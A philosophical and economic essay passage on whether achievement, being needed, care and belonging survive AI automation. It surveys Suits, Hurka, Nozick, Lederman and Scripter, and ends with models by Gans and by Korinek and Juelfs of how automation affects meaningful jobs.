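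Even so, Danaher and Nyholm have two worries about this kind of directing. Mostly an elite few get to do it, and a machine that learns for itself can leave even its designers without much credit. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, found moves that surprised its programmers. The second worry is weaker than it looks. Although the moves weren't the programmers' achievement, they built a program that could find them, which was surely harder than winning most games of Go.

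Whether directing a machine is an achievement depends on how much the person has to know and decide. A mathematician who chooses the strategy, notices that a lemma is false and rejects three bad approaches contributes a lot, while someone who forwards the problem and waits contributes almost nothing. As AI gets better at choosing strategies and catching its own mistakes, more people will end up just forwarding problems unless they deliberately keep some of the work for themselves. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse told the Harvard Gazette that he now regards the AI model Claude as a co-author whose work still needs a person to judge it. He worries that people who grow up with such tools won't be motivated to get the education that judging requires.

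*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter 2024) separates a weak claim, that automation may open some achievement gaps, from a strong claim, that it may reduce the possibilities for achievement overall. The single-prompt proof supports only the weak claim. The strong claim also depends on how many people get to direct machines, how long directing them stays difficult, and what people can achieve elsewhere. Danaher and Nyholm suggest some workplace remedies, such as letting workers add their own carvings to machine-made furniture, but they think the ultimate solution may be to look for achievement outside work, in hobbies, sport, art and family projects.

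### Choosing the hard way

The main answer to the argument from achievement is that if machines remove the difficulties people have to face, people can choose others. Bernard Suits developed this idea in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue that defends the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ant worked. Playing a game, he wrote, is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Passages in The Marginalian (2026) show that he knew how odd this was. People would think it irrational to add obstacles to any other activity for no reason, but games seem to require them.

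Suits's full definition has three parts, which golf illustrates. A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole, a goal anyone can understand without knowing the game. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball down the fairway. And the golfer accepts the rules because they make golf possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would rather have the machine. By this definition, a mathematician who turns down AI because she wants to find the proof herself is playing a game. Her colleague who works without AI because his university won't pay for it is, like the farmer, not playing one.

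Suits then imagines a utopia in which people can have every useful thing without effort. He argues that games would be everyone's main pursuit there, and that game-playing is therefore the supreme good. One inhabitant could order houses by telepathy but decides to build them himself, because carpentry takes more skill.

Hurka isn't persuaded that games are the supreme good, but he thinks they are good in themselves, for two reasons. First, good games such as chess, unlike rock, paper, scissors, are difficult in a complicated way, with many steps and varied skills, so winning one can score highly in his model. Second, most players love the difficulty for its own sake, and Hurka thinks that loving a good thing for what makes it good is a further good. A golfer who plays only for money misses this second good, as would a mathematician who avoided AI only to impress her colleagues.

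A possible objection in Danaher and Nyholm's paper is that people can't earn extra praise by making something arbitrarily harder. Golf looks like a counterexample, and Danaher and Nyholm themselves praise Lee Sedol for winning 18 world titles at Go, which they consider neither good nor bad for the world. Both judgements can be right. A surgeon who operated with her weaker hand for the challenge would deserve blame because her patient would bear the risk, but the difficulty a golfer takes on harms nobody else. The obstacles in a good game also reward practice and judgement, while lead boots would mostly make a golfer tired.

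*The AI-Extended Student Mind* applies Suits's idea to education and argues that ChatGPT often removes a deliberate inefficiency that makes learning meaningful. But the student's obstacle, unlike the golfer's, isn't unnecessary in Suits's sense. If the goal is to understand calculus, getting the answers from a machine isn't a quicker way to reach it, because the student still needs to do the hard part.

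### A whole life of games

Danaher extends the idea to a whole society. In an essay on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, he took up the writer Bob Black's call for a new way of life based on play, and drew on Suits and Hurka to ask whether people could flourish in it. He later defended a utopia of games in *Automation and Utopia*. Such a utopia would address a problem with his own case against work, which is that people who welcome the end of their jobs will still need a way to achieve things.

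The philosopher Christopher Yorke objects that Suits's utopia is unintelligible, an argument Danaher sets out in Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). Yorke argues that to make sense of the utopia, people need a clear idea of what its games would involve, especially since they would have to start designing them now, and that they have no such idea. This asks too much. Nobody in 1850 could have described a modern video game, but people could easily have understood that their descendants would invent new games and enjoy them. Danaher also notes that, by Suits's definition, everything people did in such a society would in a sense be a game. That would include carpentry and proving theorems, and people already know what those are like.

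In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines a more extreme world, where people have built superintelligent AI safely and governed it well. They have reached what he calls "post-instrumentality", in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, and technology has made human nature entirely malleable. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this world with the "shallow" utopias of most earlier writers, whose inhabitants still have problems but handle them better.

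If people can change their own nature, games become harder to defend. A chess player now improves through years of practice. In Bostrom's world she might be able to install the skill overnight, or give herself the satisfaction of winning without playing at all. She could rule these things out, just as climbers rule out helicopters. But she could also remove her wish to follow the rule, so the game would stay difficult only as long as she chose to keep that wish. She might still manage this, since people already keep vows and diets they could drop tomorrow, but it would take more willpower than chess does now, at least if willpower stayed hard to acquire.

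Bostrom asks what the point of human existence would be in a world where people's efforts had no practical use. A reviewer quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* complains that Bostrom surveys all the possible answers and leaves the question open. The complaint is reasonable, but a confident answer would have been hard to support because nobody has observed people in that position.

### When a button would do

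Hurka thinks games are in one respect a lesser good. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man spends his life working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of his efforts, his life has gone better than if the city had been destroyed, even if he dies before finding out. A chess champion can't have this kind of success, because nothing important depends on the position of the pieces. If pushing a button could produce food and cure diseases, people could still go through the complex procedures of farming and medicine, but Hurka says those activities would lack the additional value that comes from actually feeding or curing people.

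However, an achievement can't be diminished merely because the result would have happened anyway. If Charles Martin Hall hadn't discovered how to smelt aluminium in 1886, Paul Héroult would still have worked it out, but that hardly makes Hall's discovery a minor achievement. A baker feeds his customers even if the shop next door would have sold them bread. Without Hall, somebody else would still have had to solve the problem, whereas with a button nobody has to. The strongest version of Hurka's point seems to be that the button removes the need for anyone's effort, not just a particular person's.

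Tasioulas argues that if a society restricted AI to protect jobs, the people in those jobs might be troubled by a sense that their work was pointless, because they would know that AI could do it just as well and much more efficiently. He compares them to people who held unnecessary government-created jobs in the Soviet Union.

A helicopter that can reach the summit takes away none of the value of climbing there on foot, because nobody needed the climbers to be on the summit. Karlan makes the same point about sprinters, who can be proud of their speed even though a fighter jet is faster. He concedes that when a machine becomes the best at something, people lose the distinction of being the best, which is what Lee said troubled him when he retired from professional Go. But Karlan thinks most of the value was always in the games themselves.

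A doctor has much more to lose. Her work is an achievement partly because it makes people well, and the button would do that without her. If the button were also safer, she would wrong her patients by refusing to press it, even if she loved the difficulty of her work. The mathematician is somewhere in between. The button gives the world a true theorem, but it can't understand the theorem for her, and usually nobody suffers if she spends another year looking for her own proof. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that the value of human intellectual life cannot depend on people being indispensable to knowledge, which is a sensible position for mathematicians but harder for doctors to take.

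The size of the loss also depends on what "difficult" means. Bradford measures difficulty by what a task demands of the person doing it, so the task is no easier for that person if a button in the next room could do it. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) defends measuring difficulty by how hard others would have to work to compete. If those others can press the button, many achievements would count as easy, including some that took ten years. A defender of this account could count only rivals who use the same means, but that amounts to adding a rule, as games do.

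Even if achievement keeps its value, people may lose the chance to pursue it. Karlan's example is predicting the structure of proteins, which took skill and ingenuity before DeepMind's AlphaFold. A biologist could still learn to do it by hand as a kind of game, but universities paid for the skill because it was useful to science, so they have little reason to fund it now. Achievements also take time, training and money, and Karlan warns that if institutions stop paying, the people who can keep achieving difficult things will often be those who were already well off.

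None of this shows that people should refuse the button. Hurka cites G. E. Moore's observation that a perfect world would have no compassion for real pain, because it would have no pain. Compassion is a great good, but nobody should keep people in pain to preserve it. Similarly, Hurka thinks a world without useful work could be better on balance than any world that needs it. If a button could cure every disease, doctors would lose something of value, but the loss would be worth accepting. The case for keeping the difficulty is much stronger where the product matters less, or where people can have both the product and the activity.

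### The experience machine

If feeling good is all that matters, people may not need achievement. Jeff Behrends, a philosopher at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that frictionless pleasures might then be enough, and that AI makes this old dispute about wellbeing much more practical. The best-known argument against the view comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that stimulates the brain to give a person the pleasure of any activity they like. Someone inside might believe she was discovering a cure for cancer or climbing Everest. If her life still seems to lack something, pleasure isn't the only thing that matters.

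Hurka uses Nozick's experience machine to support the value of achievement. He says the woman in the machine lacks a rational connection to reality, because her beliefs are false and she never reaches her goals. But the example supports the value of effort less than it might seem to. Suppose the machine simulates a brutal climb and leaves the trying to her. She has to force herself up every slope, so her will gets the exercise that Bradford values, but she still hasn't climbed Everest. Someone who cures real patients by pressing a button makes no effort, but she knows what she is doing and changes the world as she intended. The experience machine gives no reason to think less of her. Hurka can say that her achievement is small because it involved so few steps, but that follows from his scoring model, not from Nozick's example.

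Nozick did go on to consider something closer to the button, a "result machine" that would produce in the world any result its user would have produced. He was disturbed that such machines would live people's lives for them. An AI that writes a proof on request is a modest version of this machine. His reaction will appeal to anyone who wants to find the proof but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, and both attitudes seem reasonable.

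The skill and competition in games can be real. A chess player faces a real opponent and can see three moves further than she could last year. The same is true of a game in a virtual world, as long as the players know that it is a game, so Danaher's utopia needn't be an experience machine. But games lack a worthwhile end. In his reply to Hurka in *Games and the Good*, Tasioulas contends that the main good in games is play rather than achievement. If he is right, a surgeon who retires because of AI and takes up chess has found something good, but not the kind of good she had in surgery. A surgical simulator might be closer, since it would use the same skills and be just as hard, but playing it well wouldn't help any patients.

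## Being needed, showing care and belonging

Being needed means that a useful result would be missing or worse without your contribution, and a simulator can't give the retired surgeon that. Games also do little for someone who wants to show a grieving friend that they care, or for someone who has spent thirty years becoming a truck driver. These goods depend on other people, so taking up a harder hobby isn't enough to get them back.

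### If nobody's work is needed

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, writes that about once a week since ChatGPT came out, he has felt dread at the thought that everyone might lose their job. To work out whether the dread is justified, he assumes the best case, in which machines do all the necessary work and people live well on the results.

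He starts with discovery. As a child he admired the polar explorers Amundsen and Scott, and he points out that nobody can be the first to see a place that someone has already seen. If AI proves all the theorems, people can no longer build their lives around finding new ones. Part of him would like this to be a decisive objection to AI, but he decides that being first doesn't matter in itself. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would have gone no worse, because he still saved all those people.

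The example of an alien that discovered penicillin before Fleming counts against the idea that being first matters, but it offers little reassurance about AI. The alien never shared its penicillin with anyone on Earth, so people still needed Fleming's. An AI that found a drug first would presumably share it, so a biologist who found the same drug a year later would save nobody.

Lederman calls this the loss of service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs and wants. He thinks service is good in itself and makes the lives of nurses, teachers and even bankers go better. If machines met every important need, no service would be left to do, and he thinks everyone should agree that something of value would be lost. The young Karl Marx would have gone much further. In his 1844 notebooks, he wrote that people come to recognise themselves in one another by producing what others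 need, and that they fully realise their nature only in this way. On that view, a world without needed work would be a catastrophe even if everyone in it were comfortable.

Lederman finds this appealing but rejects it, partly because so much work is bad. He tells the story of Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan. Luo couldn't find a job that left him time for himself, so he cycled to Tibet and back and started reading philosophy. In 2021 he wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice", which resonated with overworked young people across China.

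Lederman also thinks much would survive. People would still love their families and friends. They could enjoy better art than any human has made, train for marathons, and come to understand important truths even if a machine had understood them first. They could also keep working on their own characters, which he considers the one job no machine can take away. That last claim is doubtful, since the AI that Amodei imagines, which tells a person what to do and say all day, would take over much of that work.

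The closest parallel he finds for his feelings is the decline of the dialects of Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps where his in-laws live. The dialects had words for every stage of preparing a chestnut, and near one village every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures had its own name. Young people now drive up too fast to name the places. The loss is worth grieving, but even the old people don't wish to go back fifty years, when they were less sure of a meal. A future without needed work could likewise be much better overall and still leave people with something to grieve for.

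Some of Lederman's grief is about belonging more than usefulness. He describes his own research as a backwater, but he understands enough of what leading scientists and artists do to feel part of a joint human effort. He fears that the work of superintelligent machines would be as alien to him as human work is to a cockroach. Football fans feel part of a team without playing, but they have to be able to follow the match. This loss might therefore be smaller than he expects if AI systems are good at explaining their work.

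He concludes that the new world could be much better but would mean the death of his culture, and he expects his dread to stay. Replying to readers under the essay, he said he had wanted to show that many people are hostile to such a world out of personal grief, not a well-founded belief that it would be worse. But if service is good in itself, as he says, they are also grieving for something valuable. His view that the new world could be better then depends on how much love, art and chosen projects matter compared with service, and he doesn't explain how to compare them.

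His readers weighed them differently. One thought it hopeless to expect most people to find meaning in goals that don't go beyond games. Another, who had been retired for over four years and spent the time on films, books and video games, was happy without looking for meaning.

### Who made the choices

Lederman asks about all needed work at once, but it may be more useful to ask which activities lose their meaning when a machine takes part in them. In *After Virtue*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre uses the word "practice" for a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. He counts chess and farming as practices, but not tic-tac-toe or planting turnips. People get certain rewards from a practice only by trying to meet its standards.

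The Hidden-Output Test, a thought experiment from 2026, relies on a distinction between standards that have one right answer, such as the format of a citation, and standards that people can meet in many ways, such as the force of an argument. A machine that handles the citations is a tool, but if it also supplies the argument, it takes over the part that gave the activity its meaning.

In this imagined test, a student can no longer see an essay once she finishes it. An interviewer who can still see it asks how she tried to make it persuasive and where that shows in the text. She can answer if she did the thinking, even if the essay is bad, but not if she pasted the question into an AI and never saw the result. The test covers only first drafts. Someone who edits an AI's draft doesn't count as its author, because she is responding to choices the AI has already made.

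This works well for a condolence letter. A writer who remembers why he chose the story about the dead woman's garden has done much of what the letter was for. But the rule about first drafts seems too strict, since an editor who replaces the AI's argument with their own could answer most of the interviewer's questions.

The bigger limitation is that the test detects authorship but not whether anybody needed the work. A poet whose sonnets nobody reads would pass easily, while a bricklayer whose wall keeps a family dry might have little to tell the interviewer, and MacIntyre doesn't count bricklaying as a practice. Under the framework behind the test, whether a tumour is malignant is a question with a single right answer, so an AI that took over the radiologists' scans would just be a tool. That may be the right outcome for the patients, but the radiologists would still have lost what Lederman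 calls service.

### Effort as a sign of care

Downes and Mines, who teach management and information management at Victoria University of Wellington, argue in *There's nothing irrational about resisting AI* that effort can give people things that efficiency can't. They say effort helps people develop themselves, shows others how much they care, and lets them see themselves as good, hardworking members of society. This is their reply to the claim, often made about people who avoid AI, that they are afraid of it or don't understand it.

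Self-development is close to Bradford's account of achievement, and it is the easiest of the three to get from a game. An AI picture does little for someone who wants to become a painter, because she needs the practice. But she practises in order to improve, and if a better teacher could get her to the same level in half the time, she would be silly to refuse. Downes and Mines say that effort has value "in and of itself", but in this example it is a means to gaining skill. The view Johnson King gave the Harvard Gazette is easier to defend. For some work, she wants the result to reflect well on her, so it matters to her both that the paper is right and that she wrote it.

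Showing care is a stronger reason, because it involves somebody else. Effort is a good sign of care because a person who cared very little wouldn't spend an evening on a letter. As with the hospital's letters to bereaved families, a good letter is weaker evidence of care once an AI could have written it. Downes and Mines think that someone who receives an AI-written love letter might reasonably assume that it lacks some effort and meaning. That assumption can be wrong. The woman who asked ChatGPT for help with her father's eulogy was exhausted by grief, which hardly suggests that she didn't care.

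A sign of care doesn't have to be useful, so showing care could still be valuable even if machines did everything better. A husband can sit up with his sick wife while a robot nurse monitors her breathing. People can also switch to signs of care that AI doesn't make easier, such as getting on a train to visit.

Downes and Mines give the example of caring for a spouse through a long illness, where showing care is hard to separate from giving practical help. Suppose a robot can lift the wife out of bed painlessly, while her husband, who has a bad back, usually hurts her. If he insists on lifting her himself, he shows his care in a way that hurts her. He would show more care by letting the robot lift her and then making her tea.

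Their example of effort that people could automate and not miss is doing the dishes. Most people wouldn't miss washing their own, but washing up for a partner who has had an awful day is a kindness, and it isn't possible if a machine has already done it. Many small kindnesses exist only because there are chores to do. Losing them is a real drawback of automation, though few couples would give up their dishwasher to get them back.

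The third value, moral standing, is the weakest. Downes and Mines say people grow up learning that hard work makes them good and that only bad people shirk, so avoiding effort can feel wrong. This may well explain why some people resist AI, but it doesn't show they ought to. Other societies have taught different lessons. Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes eighteenth-century aristocrats who took their dignity from family and rank and saw no meaning in work.

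The norm against laziness also discourages people from leaving their share of the work to others, which can matter less when machines do the work. Flatmates are right to resent someone who never washes up, because they have to do it for him, but they no longer have that reason if he buys a dishwasher. While the norm lasts, however, people who ignore it may lose their neighbours' respect, so they have a practical reason to appear busy.

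### Why other sources of meaning may not help

A common reply to worries about lost work is that people can find meaning elsewhere, in their families, hobbies, clubs or politics. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, calls this the Other Sources objection. Danaher goes further and claims that these alternatives are better than work, which Scripter calls the Better Sources objection.

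Scripter accepts Susskind's point that people could lead meaningful lives in a society that wasn't built around jobs. He is concerned with the period before such a society exists, when some people have lost their jobs and many others still have theirs. Someone who loses a job then lives among people who treat paid work as the normal way to contribute and earn respect, and may come to feel like a failure.

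Scripter also thinks meaning comes from commitments that people build up over years. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote about "ground projects", the undertakings that give someone a reason to go on living. People can't replace these at will. A designer who loses her work to AI may have neither training nor interest in music or sport, however much they mean to others. Other sources of meaning exist, but she may not be able to use them. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem.

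Speed and scale make the loss worse. Scripter uses the term *meaning whack* for the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life, and *meaning wipe* for the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or a role. If self-driving lorries replaced truckers within a couple of years, a man who thinks of himself as a trucker would suffer both. He would lose his job and have no other trucking job to move to. New jobs in Silicon Valley wouldn't help him much. Scripter suspects that a guaranteed income will be necessary, but it would pay his bills without replacing the meaning he got from his work.

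This is convincing about the trucker, though it leaves open how many people are like him. Retirement can also end a career overnight, and plenty of people cope with it, but they know it is coming and nobody thinks less of them for it. Advance warning and other people's respect might therefore make the loss much easier to bear.

A person's attachment to a job doesn't show that the job was worth keeping. Someone who has marketed cigarettes for thirty years may identify with the work as strongly as a nurse does with nursing. Scripter's account can accommodate this by requiring that the project be worthwhile as well as deeply felt.

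The argument also holds only for a time. It is a good reason to give today's truckers time, and Scripter is sympathetic to slowing AI development and adoption. But it doesn't justify training new truckers once machines drive better. Lederman agrees that the next generation will know how to live without work. If he is right that service is good in itself, though, they will still lack something good, even if they don't miss it.

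### A fragile and unequal good

Even before AI, people could not count on staying needed. Lederman mentions William Shanks, a Victorian mathematician who spent years calculating a table of reciprocals of prime numbers by hand. Sixty years after his death, a machine could have produced the table in a day.

The feeling of being useful was never shared equally. Collier draws on the broadcaster Studs Terkel's interviews with Chicago workers in the early 1970s, in which everyone from farm labourers to advertising executives complained of being treated like a robot. The happiest were those who felt skilled, respected and useful to their communities. Collier also describes a 1984 study by Susan Ostrander of wealthy women in a Midwestern city who raised money for institutions such as the opera and hospitals. Few of them could point to anything their work had achieved. One said, apparently by accident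 and with some embarrassment, that she got satisfaction from "that illusion of being useful".

Her embarrassment suggests that the illusion of being useful is less satisfying once a person notices it, so feeling useful may not be enough. If being needed is good for people and many get too little of it, that is a reason to want more of them to have it. Surgeons and professors aren't the only people who want it. Collier quotes a Las Vegas bartender, out of work when the casinos closed during the pandemic, who didn't want "free money for no work" and wanted to feel useful.

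A more serious objection is that people who want to be needed want others to lack something. Lederman suggests that no narcissism could be stranger than regretting the end of disease because it deprives you of "the chance to be a hero". A doctor who wanted malaria to continue so that she could keep treating it would deserve this criticism. But a doctor can be delighted that malaria is gone and still miss her clinic. She would be wrong only if she wanted the disease back or had stood in the way of someone who could treat it better.

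The objection also wrongly assumes that every need is a misfortune. A string quartet needs a viola player, but the other three musicians don't suffer because of it. They like needing each other, so the violist can hope that they go on needing her without wishing them any harm. Needs like these are common among people who play, argue or build things together, and much less common in hospitals.

Holding back a machine is harder to defend. In *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, Cordasco and Véliz (2025) ask whether societies should shield people from AI to protect their self-esteem and the meaning they find in work. They consider halting only the technology that would replace workers, and halting all technological development, and conclude that neither would achieve its aim. One reason to agree about the narrower ban is Tasioulas's worry that protected jobs would feel pointless. Patients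 would suffer too if they needed a nurse only because the government had banned a machine that would look after them better.

### Friends and family

When a mother wants her son to visit, a funnier and more attentive machine doesn't meet that need, because she wants him in particular. Friends and relatives need particular people, so better machines don't automatically make those people redundant.

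Bringing up children is a harder case. Lederman describes a passage in *Deep Utopia* where Bostrom suggests that loving parents might let a robot raise their child, because it would teach the child better and never lose patience. On this view, a parent who sometimes snaps would be selfish to get in the way. Lederman isn't sure, because many of a child's needs are small and he thinks the value of people helping each other might outweigh their doing it less well. That seems right for needs like having shoelaces tied, but not when a father regularly frightens his children.

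Parents have another reason to keep some of the work. A girl needs her own father, and not just any man who is kind, largely because he is the one who has been putting her to bed. If a robot did every bedtime, she might come to need the robot instead. Attachments between people take years to form, as Scripter's attachments to work do, and often form during chores a machine could do.

Collier worries instead about what happens when relationships are all people have left. When people's standing depends on belonging to a group, everything one member does reflects on the rest, so members start to police each other and exclude outsiders. At Versailles, the duc de Saint-Simon spent much of his life disputing matters such as who could wear ceremonial headgear in front of dukes. In the 1950s the sociologist Herbert Gans lived among working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End, who worked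 just enough to support a warm social life with relatives and childhood friends. They were also suspicious of outsiders, and a boy who did too well at school might be bullied for it.

Collier adds Adam Smith's argument that when people depended on allies and relatives to survive, every friendship was partly a transaction. Once they could support themselves by their own labour, they could choose friends they liked. This challenges the view that friends should need each other as much as possible. But Smith's point is about needing friends for food and protection, and people can still need their friends' company.

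These examples don't show that a lack of work makes people clannish. The courtiers had inherited a feudal system of rank. The West Enders did have jobs, and Gans thought their distrust was mostly a sensible response to poverty, bad bosses and corrupt politicians. Collier accepts that a society freed from work by AI would start from a much saner position than Versailles did.

Still, paid work lets people earn respect from strangers for what they do, which matters most to people who don't fit in at home. A clever boy in the West End could leave and get an office job. If AI did all the office jobs, he would need some other group that welcomed newcomers and valued what he was good at.

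## Economic models of automation when work has meaning

Whether the boy has an office job to escape to depends mostly on employers, who rarely ask what a job means to the people who do it. They tend to automate a task when the machine costs less than the worker. Economists have worked out when this rule is also right for society. It works better than one might expect, but it can fail badly when part of a job's meaning comes from being needed.

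### When the cheaper choice is the right one

Suppose a bookkeeper could earn $50,000 a year in a job that means nothing to her. She values the meaning of her present job at $10,000 a year, so she will do it for $40,000. Economists call the $10,000 gap a compensating differential, a difference in pay that makes up for one job being nicer than another.

If a machine could keep the books for $45,000, the firm would keep the bookkeeper, and that would be the right choice. Replacing her would free her for work worth $50,000, but society would spend $45,000 on the machine and she would lose $10,000 of meaning, a net loss of $5,000. If the machine cost $35,000, the firm would buy it, and society would be $5,000 better off. The firm doesn't need to consider meaning separately, because her wage already reflects it. This also partly defends the hospital that considers a doctor's love of letter-writing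 only if she would leave or ask for more pay without it.

The rule works only if the bookkeeper knows what her job is worth to her and can get the other job, where her pay must match the value of what she produces. Her wage must also be free to change, and her work must not affect anyone outside the deal.

Even then, the $10,000 measures what she can afford to give up as well as how much she loves the work, so the market protects meaningful work best for people who can afford a pay cut. A single parent who loved bookkeeping just as much might be able to give up only $2,000. She would need $48,000, and the firm would replace her with the $45,000 machine. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) argue in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that people care more about the non-monetary side of work as they get richer, while workers who lose income have to put up with worse jobs.

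Many people seem to have more than pay to lose if their jobs are automated. In a survey reported in *What is Work For?* (2026), a third of workers said their work gave them purpose, learning or a sense of contributing to society. Another 23 percent valued the company of others and 17 percent the status, and these answers had no obvious connection with pay or occupation. Meaningful jobs may also be becoming easier to automate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares job satisfaction and meaning with two sets of estimates of which jobs machines could do. In the 2013 estimates, the most automatable jobs were the less satisfying ones. In the 2023 estimates, which cover generative AI, that pattern disappeared, and the exposed jobs included teaching and therapy.

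On the other side, Korinek and Juelfs cite a Gallup finding that about 85 percent of employees worldwide are not engaged in their work. They suggest that a benefit smaller than their wage could fully compensate such people for losing their jobs, since they would also gain free time. That may be right for many of them, though people can be bored by their jobs and still want to be employed.

### A machine nobody uses

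The bookkeeper's case assumes that the machine had no effect on how she felt about her work until the firm bought it. In *Replaceable but Employed*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) drops that assumption. He considers workers who value both producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. If a machine could do the task, the work is just as useful, but the worker makes less of a difference, even if nobody ever switches the machine on.

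Suppose a developer demonstrates the $45,000 machine in public, and the bookkeeper realises that the firm could manage without her. As a result, she loses $8,000 of the $10,000 worth of meaning she got from the job.

| | Before the demonstration | After the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Her pay in another job | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| What the job's meaning is worth to her | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| The wage she needs to stay | $40,000 | $48,000 |
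| The cost of the machine | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| The firm's choice | Keep her | Buy the machine |
| The cost to society of getting the books done | $40,000 | $45,000 |

The firm now chooses the machine, even though the machine is no better or cheaper than before. The firm is right to do so on cost, because once the work has lost its meaning, the machine costs $45,000 and a worker costs $48,000. The damage came earlier, when the demonstration made employing a worker more expensive.

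The developer may profit from this damage. Suppose the machine costs the developer $45,000 a year to supply. Before the demonstration, the firm would have paid at most $40,000 for it, so the developer could not have sold it at a profit. Afterwards the developer can charge almost $48,000 and earn nearly $3,000 a year. The firm pays about $8,000 more than it used to, of which the developer gets $3,000 and the remaining $5,000 is a pure loss. The bookkeeper moves to her $50,000 job and is about as well off as before.

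Developers therefore have a reason to automate the wrong jobs. Suppose a developer can build one of two machines. The first would cost $45,000 and replace a dull job that pays $50,000, saving society $5,000 and earning the developer up to $5,000. The second would cost $42,000 and replace the bookkeeper. Society would lose $2,000, but the developer could charge up to $48,000 and earn up to $6,000. Gans finds that this incentive can draw development towards the more meaningful task even though its wage is lower.

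Wages often can't adjust so neatly. Suppose instead that the machine costs $60,000, so no firm will buy it, and that an old contract pays the bookkeeper $48,000. Before the demonstration, her pay and the meaning of the work were together worth $58,000 to her. That was $8,000 more than she could get elsewhere, a surplus economists call a rent. After the demonstration, the job is worth $50,000 to her, so she stays and bears the entire $8,000 loss. If the contract had paid $44,000, she would have lost a rent of only $4,000, and the firm would have had to pay her $4,000 more to keep her.

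If she bears it all, her wage, hours and output stay the same, and a government statistician would see no effect of AI on her job. Payroll records can also miss benefits. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a software engineer who uses AI for routine debugging and might spend the extra time refining a tool she enjoys working on, for the same pay.

The loss also spreads to firms that never become customers. If 900 other firms each keep a bookkeeper like her because the machine doesn't suit them, one demonstration costs those firms and their workers a combined $7.2 million a year. The developer neither collects anything from these firms nor has to compensate them, so it has no reason to count their loss. This is an externality like the one in the hospital letters.

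The bookkeeper's reaction makes sense. She was probably replaceable before, since the firm could have hired another bookkeeper, but the machine, like Hurka's button, removes the need for anyone to do the work. She still saves the firm some money while she is the cheaper option, but the books would get done without her. The $8,000 figure is invented, though, and the true one can't be derived from the model. It might be close to zero for someone who mainly likes her colleagues.

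Some of the loss may also rest on a false belief about what machines can do. Gans distinguishes a machine's technical quality from its public prominence in the first version of his abstract. Better quality improves output, but publicity alone only weakens human work. A company could do this harm by showing off a system that fails whenever anyone tries to use it. If the machine works, the demonstration is at least honest, and few people would want to hide inventions from workers to protect their sense of purpose.

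### What the wage leaves out

Gans's bookkeeper knows exactly what her job means to her, and that meaning affects no one else. Korinek and Juelfs consider what happens when workers don't know exactly what their jobs mean to them and that meaning also affects other people.

In the model, a planner tries to maximize total wellbeing and can distribute work and income freely. People differ in how much they produce and how much they enjoy working. As machines produce more, the planner lets people stop working, beginning with those who produce little and dislike their jobs, because an hour off benefits them as much as anyone else and society loses the least. A person should keep working, even when she produces nothing of use to anyone, if her first hour of work benefits her more than the hour of leisure it replaces.

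This last result is hard to reconcile with Gans's model. Korinek and Juelfs assume that enjoyment of work depends on how long someone works and that automation doesn't change it. That is plausible for the enjoyment of company or of having a reason to get up in the morning, but not for the satisfaction of being useful, which disappears when the work becomes useless. Their planner might keep a retired clerk busy in a sociable office for years, but couldn't restore his feeling that people relied on him.

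People can also work more or less than is best for society, for two reasons. First, work affects others. Colleagues enjoy each other's company, and a society with decent jobs may be more stable, but commuters clog the roads and people who work long hours to get ahead lower the relative standing of others. Second, people misjudge what work does for them. Korinek and Juelfs call this an internality, meaning a cost or benefit to themselves that people fail to take into account. A lonely man may turn down a job that would have cheered him up, and a workaholic may believe work makes him happy when he would be happier at home.

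They combine these into a formula for how much a government should add to a person's pay for an hour of work:

*subsidy = (benefit to others + true benefit to the worker − benefit the worker expects) ÷ value of an extra dollar to the worker*

The division converts these non-monetary benefits into dollars. Suppose an hour of the lonely man's work would be worth $3 to his colleagues, and he expects to get $2 worth of company and purpose out of it but would really get $4 worth. The right subsidy is $5 an hour, which is the $3 benefit to his colleagues plus the $2 benefit to himself that he doesn't expect. For the workaholic, the sum could easily be negative, in which case the government should tax his extra hours. So the formula doesn't justify encouraging work in general.

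Without such a correction, a firm may automate a job that a town's social life depends on, because the firm doesn't pay for what the town loses. The lonely man may also accept a redundancy payment cheerfully and regret it later. But a government would struggle to put numbers on these effects, and Korinek and Juelfs note that people disagree about which effects of work are good. They think supporting jobs for people who want them may be sensible during a transition. In the long run, they expect society to find better ways of providing company and purpose than making people work for them.

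Training is another benefit that wages may leave out. A firm that gives simple accounts to a junior bookkeeper is also teaching her the trade, and if she leaves, her next employer gets much of the benefit. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models how people acquire practical skills that are hard to write down. He finds that competitive markets automate more early-career work than is good for society, which is one way deskilling can happen.

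### Machines that are only slightly cheaper

A machine that does the work for a tenth of the price makes society richer, and the gains could pay for a lot of compensation for the workers it displaces. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces. It causes the same upheaval but produces little gain.

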